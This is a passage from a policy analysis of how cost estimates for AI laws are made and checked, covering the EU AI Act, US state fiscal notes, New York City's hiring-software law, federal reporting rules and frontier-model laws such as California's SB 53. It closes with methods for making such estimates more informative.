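| Simplify documents for companies just above the small-firm limit | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| Stop registering systems that providers judge exempt | 1,485 companies × €100 | €0.15 million |

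Between half and three-quarters of the total saving comes from AI literacy, and the figure of €1,000 per company is a judgment. In a Commission survey of companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early, 36 percent put their extra yearly cost at up to €10,000, and 28 percent put it higher. The Commission chose a much lower number because large companies were overrepresented in the survey and because companies would do some training anyway. Both are sensible reasons for a lower number, but not for €1,000 in particular. At €500 this saving would be €111 million, and at €2,000 it would be €446 million. The calculation also leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees, although the duty covered them too.

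The 34 percent is the extra cost companies would face if they had to comply without standards. It comes from the same survey, which had 44 responses. Of those who answered the question, a fifth expected their costs to rise by more than 80 percent, 13 percent expected a rise of 50 to 80 percent, 27 percent expected 20 to 50 percent, and 40 percent gave no figure.

The average is 34 percent only if everyone in the last group counts as expecting no increase. Leaving that group out raises the average to 57 percent and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. The percentages are consistent with a total of 15 or 30 answers, so the estimate rests on the guesses of 9 or 18 companies. Those companies could gain from a delay, which gave them a reason to report high costs.

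The Commission counted the delay as a recurring annual saving, but it lasts only 12 to 16 months. During that time companies avoid the whole cost of the duties as well as the extra 34 percent. By the Commission's figures, that would save them €200 million to €600 million a year. The public also goes without the protections. The Commission acknowledged that benefits for fundamental rights could come later but did not put a value on them.

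The Commission did not prepare a full impact assessment for the proposal, arguing that the changes were technical and that there were no real alternatives to compare. But it could have proposed a different delay or kept the literacy duty, and comparing these options could have shown what each would save and what the public would lose. The published savings are for the Commission's proposal, so they may not match the text adopted after negotiations.

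### What the delay means for testing the estimates

Nobody can compare the €29,277 with actual spending until companies have to comply. The first full year of duties for the listed uses will be 2028, and for regulated products 2029. The Commission plans to evaluate the Act in 2029, when it will have at most two years of data on the listed uses and much less on products.

Even then, researchers will not be able to test the study's totals directly. Renda and colleagues estimated costs for 2025, in a market they expected to be worth €32 billion to €66 billion. By 2029 the market will be a different size, and many systems will run on general-purpose models that companies did not have in 2021. Researchers could still check the cost per system if they ask companies to separate what they spent because of the Act from what they would have spent anyway. Some companies began preparing years before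 the deadline, so a survey that covers only 2028 would miss part of the cost.

The number of high-risk systems should be easier to check, because providers must enter many of them in an EU database. The database won't show what share of all AI systems are high-risk, since no register lists all the others. The Commission also proposed to stop requiring registration of systems in high-risk areas that providers judge exempt from the strictest duties, which it estimated would save companies €148,500 a year. Those entries are the only official record of how often providers make that judgment.

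## Texas, Utah and New York City: estimating the work of enforcement

The European Commission estimated that each EU country would need 1 to 25 enforcement staff. US states have had to make similar guesses for their own AI laws, and those in fiscal notes from Texas, Utah and Colorado differ widely. New York City's law on hiring software has applied since July 2023, so the city's experience can be used to check such guesses.

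The hardest part to forecast is the casework, which depends largely on what people outside the agency do:

*hours of casework = violations × share that people report × share of reports the agency investigates × hours per case*

Errors in these terms compound. If companies break the law twice as often as expected, people report twice the expected share of violations, and the agency investigates every report instead of half, the casework takes eight times as long. The hours per case can also rise steeply when a company fights in court, and a lawsuit against the law itself can delay enforcement, as xAI's did in Colorado. Analysts have no past cases to work from, as with a new crime.

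### Texas: a detailed budget with no caseload

Texas enacted HB 149 in 2025. It bans certain uses of AI, requires some disclosure to consumers and lets the attorney general sue violators. The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) estimated the cost at $24.9 million over the first two budget years, with 20 new staff. The table groups the figures by purpose.

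| Cost | 2026 | Each year from 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attorney general: pay for 12 staff | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| Attorney general: outside experts | $4.00 million | $4.00 million |
| Attorney general: technology and project management | $4.39 million | $0.08 million |
| Department of Information Resources: pay for 8 staff | $1.07 million | $1.07 million |
| Department of Information Resources: technology | $3.00 million | $3.00 million |
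| Benefits and equipment for all 20 staff | $0.86 million | $0.80 million |
| Total | $14.59 million | $10.22 million |

Only about $16 million of the $24.9 million is for enforcement. The rest, including the $3 million a year for technology at the Department of Information Resources, mostly pays for a "sandbox", a program in which companies can test AI systems without the usual licenses. Anyone comparing Texas with a state that has no sandbox should subtract the sandbox money.

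The attorney general's biggest recurring cost is $4 million a year for outside experts, such as machine learning engineers who would help with investigations and testify in court. The analysts did not say how many complaints, investigations or lawsuits they expected. At an assumed $500 an hour, $4 million would pay for 8,000 hours, which might be spent on one large lawsuit or dozens of small inquiries. An auditor could later compare the $4 million with actual spending, but couldn't tell whether the analysts had misjudged the number of cases or the cost of each.

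The analysts wrote that "the fiscal impact cannot be determined" because they did not know how much the attorney general would collect in penalties and legal fees, or when. The note calls the $24.9 million a "net impact", but it is a gross cost that leaves out this income. The total also includes nothing for the licensing agencies, which can suspend the licenses of people who break the law and impose penalties of up to $100,000.

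Two months earlier, the Legislative Budget Board had published an estimate of $27.9 million for the bill as introduced. Unlike Kansas, Texas gave legislators a new figure for the amended text. But actual spending may be a poor test of the new figure, because agencies did not have to carry out the law unless legislators specifically funded it. Enforcement was also uncertain because, as the Office of the Texas Governor noted when it announced the signing, Congress was considering a bill that, as then drafted, would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years.

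### Utah: one violation a year

The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note 1st Sub. H.B. 286 (Buff)* (2026), on an AI transparency bill, does state a caseload. It assumes that one company a year would commit a first violation and pay the maximum of $1 million. The estimate excludes later violations, which could cost a company up to $3 million.

The same note can make the bill look like a cost or a source of income, depending on which line a legislator reads.

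| What the figure covers | Yearly effect from 2027 |
| --- | --- |
| The state's general funds only | −$105,000 |
| All accounts, with one $1 million fine a year | +$772,300 |
| All accounts, with the same spending and no fines | −$227,700 |

The first two figures come from the analysts, and the third comes from removing the fine. The note's headline figure is −$159,800, which combines the yearly loss of $105,000 with a one-time cost of $54,800. It excludes the fine because that money would go into a new account reserved for enforcing the law.

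Whether the bill makes or loses money depends on the assumed fine, which is a weak assumption because it requires a different company each year to break the law, lose or settle, and pay the full amount. If that happened once every five years, fines would average $200,000 a year, less than the $227,700 in yearly spending. The attorney general's office was also supposed to draw its $122,700 a year for litigation from the new account. If companies obeyed the law, or if the first case took several years, the account would have no fines to pay for the lawyers.

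### Colorado: a chatbot law at zero

Colorado's HB 26-1263, signed in May 2026, sets rules for chatbots from January 2027. Operators must estimate users' ages, keep sexually explicit content from minors, prevent minors from becoming emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and refer users who mention suicide to a crisis service. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026) estimated that the law would cost the state $0 and require no additional staff.

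The analysts counted the work of collecting and publishing companies' annual reports, which they thought the Department of Law could do within its existing budget. They gave no figure for investigations or lawsuits. They expected slightly more work for several offices, including the Judicial Department, but did not say what the Judicial Department's work would be. They didn't mention rulemaking either, although the Department of Law's draft rules of October 2026 covered both SB 26-189 and a chatbot law.

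Checking whether a company had prevented emotional dependence would take experts and probably a long investigation. Texas budgeted $4 million a year for that kind of work. An estimate of zero is plausible only if the department rarely makes such checks.

Enforcement should cost more in Texas than in Utah or Colorado, because Texas is a much larger state and HB 149 is a broader law. But only Utah's analysts published the number of violations they expected, so nobody can tell how much of the gap between the three estimates comes from different assumptions about how often companies will break the law.

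### New York City's law on hiring software

Colorado's analysts assumed that companies would mostly obey SB 26-189. New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few AI laws old enough to test that kind of assumption. The New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, the text of the law, bars employers from using certain software to screen job candidates or employees up for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit online and notify candidates. Penalties run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use is a separate violation.

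The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. *Report on the Fiscal 2023 Preliminary Plan* (Kabore, 2022) lists $2.6 million in new funding for the department to protect delivery workers and regulate delivery apps, but nothing for Local Law 144, which the city had adopted a few months earlier. The department also had 81 vacant posts. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the mayor's office had provided no new resources to make up for this.

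Few employers appeared to comply. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in the fall of 2023, with up to 30 minutes for each site. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures are not a violation rate, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the department's rules, software counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and an outsider can't tell which duties apply. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The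 sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

A longer search by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), reported in *Auditing the Audits*, had similar results. It took hundreds of hours and found 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all of it would fall under the law. The city keeps no public register of audits, so this count may be incomplete.

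### Complaints received and violations missed

The department relied on complaints and received hardly any. Its spokesman said in January 2024 that it had received none, according to the NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, counts two complaints in that period. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) says only that there were "very few".

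The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 hotline. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. In one case the operator told the caller to complain to the employer. But lost calls can't be the main reason that only two complaints were recorded. Even if every complaint came by phone and the hotline lost three-quarters of them, only about eight people would have tried to complain. It is more likely that applicants seldom know that software has scored them, or that the law exists.

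The department had also looked at 32 companies that had published audits, and it found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. The 17 are unconfirmed, and the department refused to investigate them all fully. Because the group included only companies that had published audits, all of them had at least tried to comply, and companies that ignored the law were left out.

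According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations on its own.

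Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller later concluded that the department had that power and rarely used it. The law's text seems to support the Comptroller, at least on bringing cases, since it lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct violations without first receiving a complaint. But it doesn't give the department special powers to demand companies' records, so proactive work might still be slow and expensive.

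A forecast of few cases would have been right for New York, though the low number doesn't show that companies obeyed the law. Timko and Schmidt describe enforcement actions as rare, and neither they nor DLA Piper mention a fine. Utah's method would have failed here because assuming one employer a year that broke the law every day would have added $547,500, the most such an employer could owe, to the estimate of annual revenue.

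### Low measured costs

Weak enforcement lowers costs for companies as well as government, because companies that ignore a law spend less on it, as coke producers did under OSHA's 1976 standard. In New York, researchers can't tell how many employers are ignoring the law. Suppose employers in a city spend a total of $325,000 on complying, at $6,500 each. That means 50 employers complied, but the law might cover only those 50 or it might cover 400. A forecast of $2.6 million, which assumes that 400 employers are covered and all comply, would be eight times the measured cost in both cases. The forecaster would have overestimated coverage in the first case and compliance in the second.

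A count of posted audits misses some spending too. Auditors told another group of researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, perhaps because bad results could help someone sue them for discrimination. Software vendors, which the law does not cover, also paid for audits, and five of the first 19 reports Wright and colleagues found came from vendors. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that some employers had stopped using the tools, even without enforcement. They had no audit to pay for, but they may have spent more on staff to read applications.

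The city's enforcement budget has since changed. Documented's *Mamdani’s Executive Budget Increases Funding for Worker Protection Agency* (2026) quotes the department's new commissioner, Samuel Levine, calling the mayor's proposal the largest investment in consumer and worker rights in the department's history. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement across the department's work. It is unclear how much of this effort will go to policing hiring software. If the department starts checking employers, it will spend more on enforcement, and more employers will pay for audits. Researchers who measured the cost of Local Law 144 in 2024 and again in 2028 could then get very different figures, even if its text had not changed.

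## Laws for frontier AI developers: few firms, unknown cost per firm

Nobody can say how many employers New York City's hiring law covers, while laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, cover so few that an analyst could nearly list them by name. Legislators define these companies by the computing power they use in training and sometimes by revenue. But no one outside the companies knows what compliance costs each one.

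The usual ways of estimating unit cost work badly here. California's economists could ask industry experts how long a cybersecurity audit takes because many firms buy one, but almost every expert on frontier models works for a covered company or sells services to one. There are also too few companies for the differences between them to average out. If 14 companies each spend $1 million and another spends $10 million, that company accounts for over 40 percent of the total.

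### A federal reporting rule: 5,000 hours for zero to 15 companies

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from any company that planned an AI training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations or had a computing cluster above a set speed. Each company would then have had 30 days to answer questions from BIS about its training plans, protections against theft and safety tests.

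In a Federal Register notice (2024), BIS estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The notice includes no wage or dollar cost and no explanation of where the 5,000 hours came from. That total is 333 hours each for 15 companies but 1,000 each for five, and if no company qualified, the total would be zero. A single total can't be right for every count in that range, so BIS should have published the hours per company.

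Three trade associations objected to the 333-hour estimate. CCIA's *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), from a computer and communications industry group, argued that it "vastly underestimates" the work. SIIA's *Response to RIN 0694-AJ55* (2024), from a software industry group, agreed, citing its members' experience. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also agreed after surveying its members. All three wanted less frequent reports, and none offered its own estimate.

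The Chamber listed who would have to contribute, including lawyers and the people who run the computers, build the models, test them and forecast customer demand. Split evenly, 333 hours a year would give each of those five groups about 17 hours a quarter. That might be enough to update an earlier report, but it seems too little for a first one. BIS planned to ask companies that had already answered a mandatory survey in January 2024 to report only changes.

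The two sides may also have used different baselines. Federal guidance tells agencies not to count work that companies do as a normal part of business. If a developer already tests its models, BIS would count only the hours spent writing up the results, while the associations may have counted some of the testing. BIS could have resolved part of the disagreement by asking the companies that answered the January survey how long it took them, but the notice gives no such figure.

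Even a large error in the estimated hours would have made little difference to the national total. At an assumed $150 an hour, 5,000 hours cost $750,000 a year. If the true number of hours were ten times higher, the cost would be $7.5 million, less than 1 percent of California's first estimate for its automated-decision rules.

The rule never got past the proposal stage, so nobody will learn how many hours the reports would have taken. It was based on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes as "now-repealed."

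### Errors in other federal paperwork estimates

BIS's figure was a routine paperwork estimate, which federal agencies must prepare before they collect information from the public. GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018) reviewed 200 of these estimates, the 50 largest at each of four agencies. In 76 of them, the agency had not converted the hours into dollars, an omission BIS later repeated. Fifty of the 76 came from the Internal Revenue Service, which mostly used a model that couldn't calculate the cost. The White House budget office approved all 76, although its own instructions required a dollar figure.

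The auditors also found large errors of arithmetic:

| Agency | What it published | What its own assumptions or documents gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agriculture | $192.9 million to keep records for country-of-origin food labels | $463.2 million |
| Health and Human Services | 12.8 million hours for a set of health insurance requirements | 30,708 hours |
| Transportation | 2.56 million hours for a vehicle inspection task | 3.02 million hours |

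The Transportation error came from leaving out 30 seconds per inspection. When millions of people fill in a form, a small mistake in the cost per form becomes a large one in the total. The BIS rule would have covered at most 15 companies, so a small mistake in the cost per company would not have grown this way.

GAO checked the agencies' arithmetic, but not how long the paperwork really took. Its review gives a few hints about that, from cases where outsiders supplied information. The Food and Drug Administration raised its estimate of the time a pharmacist needs to give a patient a medication guide from five seconds to three minutes, a 36-fold increase, after a distributor pointed out that some pharmacists have to print the guide. The Agriculture Department raised its estimate for one part of its organic food program from one hour to ten after a trade association put the work at 10 to 60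 hours.

These are selected cases and probably overstate the typical error, but they suggest that an official's unaided guess about hours can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. They also suggest that the AI trade associations gave up a chance to influence the estimate by not offering a number. The Agriculture Department discounted the association's range because it didn't come from a formal survey, but still adopted the bottom of it. Agencies rarely get such help. Of 161 public notices that GAO examined, only ten drew comments about the estimated burden, and two of those led an agency to raise its figure.

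### An early estimate per model

The Future Society, a nonprofit, published *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* in December 2023, while EU negotiators were deciding what the AI Act should require of general-purpose models. The paper is an early attempt to estimate the cost of regulating one frontier model. It estimates the cost of the strictest version then under discussion, the European Parliament's, and counts only work that developers were not already doing.

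The estimate covers five extra staff testing the model for three months or more, an evaluation by outside experts, and a flat €360,000 for technical documents and a quality management system. The costs in euros in the table are the sums of these three parts.

| Computing power used in training | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ operations | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
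| 10²⁵ operations | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ operations | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society emphasized the percentages and called the costs negligible. The percentages fall mainly because investment grows 33-fold down the table while the compliance cost less than doubles. They also depend on charging the full price of the chips and other hardware to a single model. If a company used the same hardware for five models, GPT-4's share would rise from 0.22 percent to about 0.8 percent. That is still small, but the cost in euros is more useful because it doesn't depend on how the hardware price is divided among models.

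Several inputs are weak. The flat €360,000 includes €330,000 for a quality management system, the top of the range that a medical software specialist gave Renda and colleagues. Outside evaluations had no market price in 2023 because academics and nonprofits did most of them, so The Future Society used costs from other regulated industries. It also assumed that testing takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in computing power.

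The Future Society wanted stricter binding rules, and a low estimate helped its case. But it chose some inputs that raised its estimate, such as San Francisco salaries and a second outside evaluation in case the model failed the first. By its count, companies had built ten models above 10²⁴ operations, so the rules would have cost the whole industry less than €10 million. Even if the true cost per model were five times higher, the total would be under €50 million.

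The cost is per model, so a company's total cost also depends on how often it releases models. BIS's estimate was per year, so comparing the two requires knowing how many models each company releases a year.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and those with over $500 million in yearly revenue have the most duties.

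The official analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) counts what the state would spend:

| Cost | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Department of Justice, for incident reports, investigations and enforcement | $1.1 million in 2025-26, then $2 million a year |
| Planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster | $2.5 million |
| Running CalCompute at the University of California | Unknown |
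| Labor Commissioner, for whistleblower cases | Unknown |
| Courts | Unknown, at about $1,000 per courtroom hour |
| Developers' own spending | Left out |

CalCompute has nothing to do with enforcing the safety rules, so anyone comparing SB 53 with another state's law should subtract its cost, as with the sandbox in Texas. The $2 million a year would pay for eight staff and outside consultants. If the law covered 15 companies, the $2 million would come to about $133,000 per company, more than twice what BIS's 333 hours would cost a company at $150 an hour.

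California's Department of Justice told the committee that it could not absorb this work. According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), the governor proposed a 2026-27 budget of $1.3 billion and 6,093 positions for the department. Colorado's much smaller Department of Law was supposed to enforce a chatbot law with no new staff. Whether an agency can absorb extra work depends partly on budget bargaining, so the difference between $2 million and zero is weak evidence of how much the two workloads differ.

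The committee estimated the cost of the July 2025 version of the bill. Legislators then moved incident reports from the Department of Justice to the Office of Emergency Services, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) described the new text to senators but repeated the old costs, including the Justice Department's money for a reporting system the department would no longer run, and gave no figure for the Office of Emergency Services. The estimate was outdated, like the Kansas notes on amended bills, though the total may not have changed much if the work moved to another office.

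The Office of Emergency Services must publish a summary of incident reports each year from January 2027. Those summaries should show how many cases the state handles, which the committee did not know.

### New costs and voluntary work

Supporters of SB 53 told legislators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing." If so, most of the work belongs in the baseline and the law costs developers very little. Large developers' public commitments to manage the same risks support this claim, but supporters had a reason to play down the cost.

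Even a company that already publishes the required documents faces some new costs. A false statement or a broken promise can now lead to a penalty of up to $1 million, so lawyers will probably check every safety document more carefully. Developers also have to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. The largest developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

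Putting voluntary work in the baseline also assumes that companies would have continued it without the law. A company losing ground to a rival might have cut its safety testing, and a law that prevents those cuts imposes a cost. Analysts have to measure the benefits against the same baseline, as Genest and Williams argued about California's privacy estimate.

The cost also depends on what each company promises. SB 53 penalizes a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a company that writes a short, vague one has less to comply with. A forecaster would have to guess how companies will respond to that incentive, and the frameworks that are cheapest to follow give the public the least protection.

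### New York, Illinois and the cost of an audit

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 have much the same requirements as SB 53. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists transparency reports, safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections as common to all three. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two.

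This overlap makes it easy to count the same cost three times. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on documents that satisfy all three states' laws, $100,000 per state on filings and legal review, and $500,000 on an audit that only Illinois requires.

| Law | Cost if it were the only one | Cost added in order of adoption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | $1.1 million | $1.1 million |
| New York | $1.1 million | $0.1 million |
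| Illinois | $1.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Total | $3.8 million | $1.8 million |

The company would spend $1.8 million. An opponent who adds up the three estimates would get more than double that. A New York legislator could truthfully say that the state's law costs only $100,000. Each state's analysts therefore need to say whether they assume that the other states' laws stay in force.

The audit is the clearest new cost. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that from January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with earlier laws, which relied mainly on documents that developers wrote themselves.

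Such an audit has no established price, but the costs of other checks give a rough idea. The hours and rates that California's economists used for cybersecurity audits come to $362,500 for the largest firms. The Future Society put an outside evaluation of the largest models at about €410,000. Auditors' fees in the first year of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act averaged $1.3 million. If the Illinois audit covered 15 companies, the total based on the two dollar figures would be about $5 million to $20 million a year.

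None of these checks has the same scope as the Illinois audit, and the range could easily be wrong. Fees may also start high if qualified auditors are scarce, as they were after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But even a $5 million audit would cost a company at the $500 million threshold only 1 percent of its revenue.

OpenAI endorsed SB 315, according to Crowell & Moring. The endorsement suggests that one of the most affected companies expected to be able to afford compliance, though OpenAI may also have had other reasons, such as preferring one common set of state rules to many different ones. Once audits begin, companies will have invoices for them, so audit costs should be easier to check against a forecast than the cost of staff time, which is hard to separate from work the company would have done anyway.

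### The cost of delaying a release

All these estimates cover staff time and fees. A law can also cost a developer money by delaying a model's release, but only if the work the law requires is the last thing to finish before release. A company that tests a model during training pays staff wages but loses no sales, whereas one that can start testing only when the model is otherwise ready also loses whatever the model would have earned in the meantime.

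The Future Society's figures suggest that delay could cost developers of the largest models far more than compliance work. The organization estimated that testing these models would take 5.3 months, but it counted only the testers' wages. Such a model is an investment of about €2 billion. If the company needs a 10 percent yearly return on that money, each month of delay costs it about €17 million, or 12 times the whole compliance estimate of €1.4 million. For the smallest model in the analysis, a month's delay costs about €0.5 million, less than the €0.8 million of compliance work.

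The calculation is rough. The cost is lower if the company can use its chips for other work while it waits, and higher if it loses customers to a competitor that releases first.

The state laws in force or soon to take effect probably cause little delay. California requires a developer to publish its report before or when it releases a model, but the state doesn't have to approve the model first. The Illinois audit is annual and isn't tied to a release. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, could have caused much more delay, because it would have required safety measures before training began and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. An estimate that covered only its paperwork would have left out delayed or blocked releases, which might have been its largest cost.

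Analysts seldom estimate the cost of a delayed release because their method counts only hours and purchases. Harrington and colleagues found that federal environmental analyses similarly left out the cost of disrupted production. To estimate the cost of delay, analysts would need companies' confidential release plans and sales forecasts. They would also need to know when the model would have come out without the law, which is hard to determine because companies postpone releases for many other reasons.

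Adding up companies' losses would also misstate the cost to the economy. Some of the sales that one developer loses go to another, so the sum overstates the total loss. But customers also lose a month's use of a better model, which companies' accounts don't include. The benefit of the delay is just as hard to value, since the extra month might reveal a dangerous flaw or nothing.

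## Methods for making cost estimates more informative

Cost estimates for laws go wrong for several reasons, and a method that corrects one kind of error may not correct another. The table pairs the main sources of error with the methods most likely to help.

| Source of error | Example | Method most likely to help | What it can't fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear scope | Colorado's 2024 AI law | An estimate for each reading | Which reading a court will choose |
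| Amended text | Kansas fiscal notes | An update after each amendment | Detailed rules that an agency writes later |
| Guessed inputs | California's risk assessments | A range with probabilities | A range that is itself a bad guess |
| Analysts look only at the case in hand | The SEC's estimate for Section 404 | Comparison with past laws | Laws with no close precedent |
| Unknown behavior | Appeals against probation scores | Pilots, and forecasters with good records | Behavior that changes later |
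| Nobody checks the forecast | Most regulations | A duty to measure and publish costs | Work that companies would have done anyway |

### An estimate for each reading of the law

When a definition in a bill is ambiguous, analysts can publish an estimate for each plausible meaning, keeping the cost per system the same and changing only the number of systems covered. Suppose a state's agencies use 40 machine learning programs and 400 spreadsheets that score people, and compliance costs $20,000 for each. A law that covers only the programs would cost the agencies $800,000, and one that also covers the spreadsheets would cost $8.8 million. A legislator who sees both figures can add a sentence to the bill saying whether it covers the spreadsheets.

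*The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) reports what state agencies expected to spend under AB 1018, a broad California bill on automated decisions. The State Water Board warned that the bill could cover Excel workbooks and expected to pay millions of dollars a year. The University of California's health system expected to pay $42 million at first and $24 million a year after that. Officials thought the total for all agencies might reach hundreds of millions a year, but that total doesn't show how much lower the cost would be if legislators excluded spreadsheets.

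The evidence for this method consists of cases like these rather than measured gains in accuracy. The method takes little extra work, though, because the analyst needs only a second count. If the calculation is in a spreadsheet, updating it after an amendment may mean changing one cell. Nebraska and North Dakota already update their notes within one to three days.

### Ranges with probabilities

For highly uncertain inputs, Fraas and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis, which means varying one input at a time to see how much the total changes. California's estimate for risk assessments is a good candidate, because the state's economists assumed 120 hours at $56.40 an hour for each business and varied only the share of 52,326 businesses that would be covered, from 25 to 100 percent. In an earlier article, Rinehart used $148 an hour, a crowdsourced rate for outside cybersecurity consultants.

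| Share of businesses covered | At $56.40 an hour | At $148 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 percent | $89 million | $232 million |
| 100 percent | $354 million | $929 million |

The highest total is more than ten times the lowest. Setting both inputs to the middle of their ranges, 62.5 percent and $102.20, gives $401 million. Changing one input at a time from there shows which affects the total more.

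| Input | Range | Resulting total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | 25 to 100 percent | $160 million to $642 million |
| Hourly cost | $56.40 to $148 | $221 million to $581 million |
| Hours, if they are also uncertain | 60 to 240 | $201 million to $802 million |

Coverage matters more than the hourly cost, so an analyst with extra time should use it to find out how many businesses the rule covers. But the last row shows that an input with no published range can be the largest source of error. The economists treated 120 hours as fixed, which makes it look like the most certain input, but the figure came from conversations with people in the industry. If the true figure could be anywhere from half to twice that, it is the least certain of the three inputs.

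The ends of a range are a poor guide to which costs are likely, because reaching $929 million requires both full coverage and the top hourly cost. A Monte Carlo simulation estimates how likely different costs are. A computer picks a coverage figure and an hourly cost at random from their ranges, multiplies them by the other inputs, and repeats this many thousands of times. If every value in each range is equally likely, the two inputs are unrelated, and hours are fixed at 120, half of the results are below $373 million and 80 percent are between $189 million and $661 million. Only about 13 percent are at or below the official estimate of $207 million.

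Those probabilities depend on the assumptions used to calculate them. Coverage and hourly cost are probably related, since a rule that reaches more small firms also reaches more firms without compliance staff. If the two rose and fell exactly together, the 80 percent range would widen to between $134 million and $806 million. The equal chances are also an assumption, and analysts should replace them with survey data where they can.

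A Monte Carlo simulation can't correct input ranges that are too narrow. The UK government's review *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* lists it among the traditional methods that left projects with large cost overruns, although forecasters using these methods could estimate the median or most likely cost accurately.

### A score for ranges

A simple count of hits and misses rewards forecasters who publish very wide ranges. Epidemiologists faced this problem when research groups published ranges for COVID-19 deaths and hospital admissions. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain a measure called the interval score, for which lower is better:

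*interval score = width of the range + (2 ÷ α) × distance from the range to the outcome*

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the range, and α is the probability that the forecaster assigns to outcomes outside it. For an 80 percent range, α is 0.2, so every million dollars by which the outcome misses the range adds ten points.

Suppose three forecasters each give an 80 percent range for the first-year cost of California's risk assessments, and the actual cost is either $220 million or $354 million.

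| Forecaster's range | Score if the cost is $220 million | Score if the cost is $354 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $180 million to $240 million | 60 | 60 + 10 × 114 = 1,200 |
| $189 million to $661 million | 472 | 472 |
| $0 to $5 billion | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The $5 billion range is almost certain to contain the outcome but scores worst both times. The narrow range scores best if it contains the outcome and badly if it doesn't.

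Forecasters do best under this score by giving the range they believe. Raising the top of the range by $1 million always adds one point but removes ten if the cost lies above the new top. Raising it is therefore worthwhile as long as the forecaster thinks the chance of a higher cost is more than 10 percent. The best range leaves a 10 percent chance that the cost falls above it and, by the same reasoning, a 10 percent chance that it falls below.

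The score gives more information than a count of hits and misses, as Oregon's prison forecasts illustrate. The state published a 95 percent range of plus or minus 2.1 percent, for which α is 0.05 and the multiplier is 40. Three of the ten outcomes fell outside the range, and the average score is 16.2, with 4.2 from the width and 12 from penalties for the misses. A range of plus or minus 4 percent would have contained all ten outcomes and received a better score of 8, but choosing it requires hindsight.

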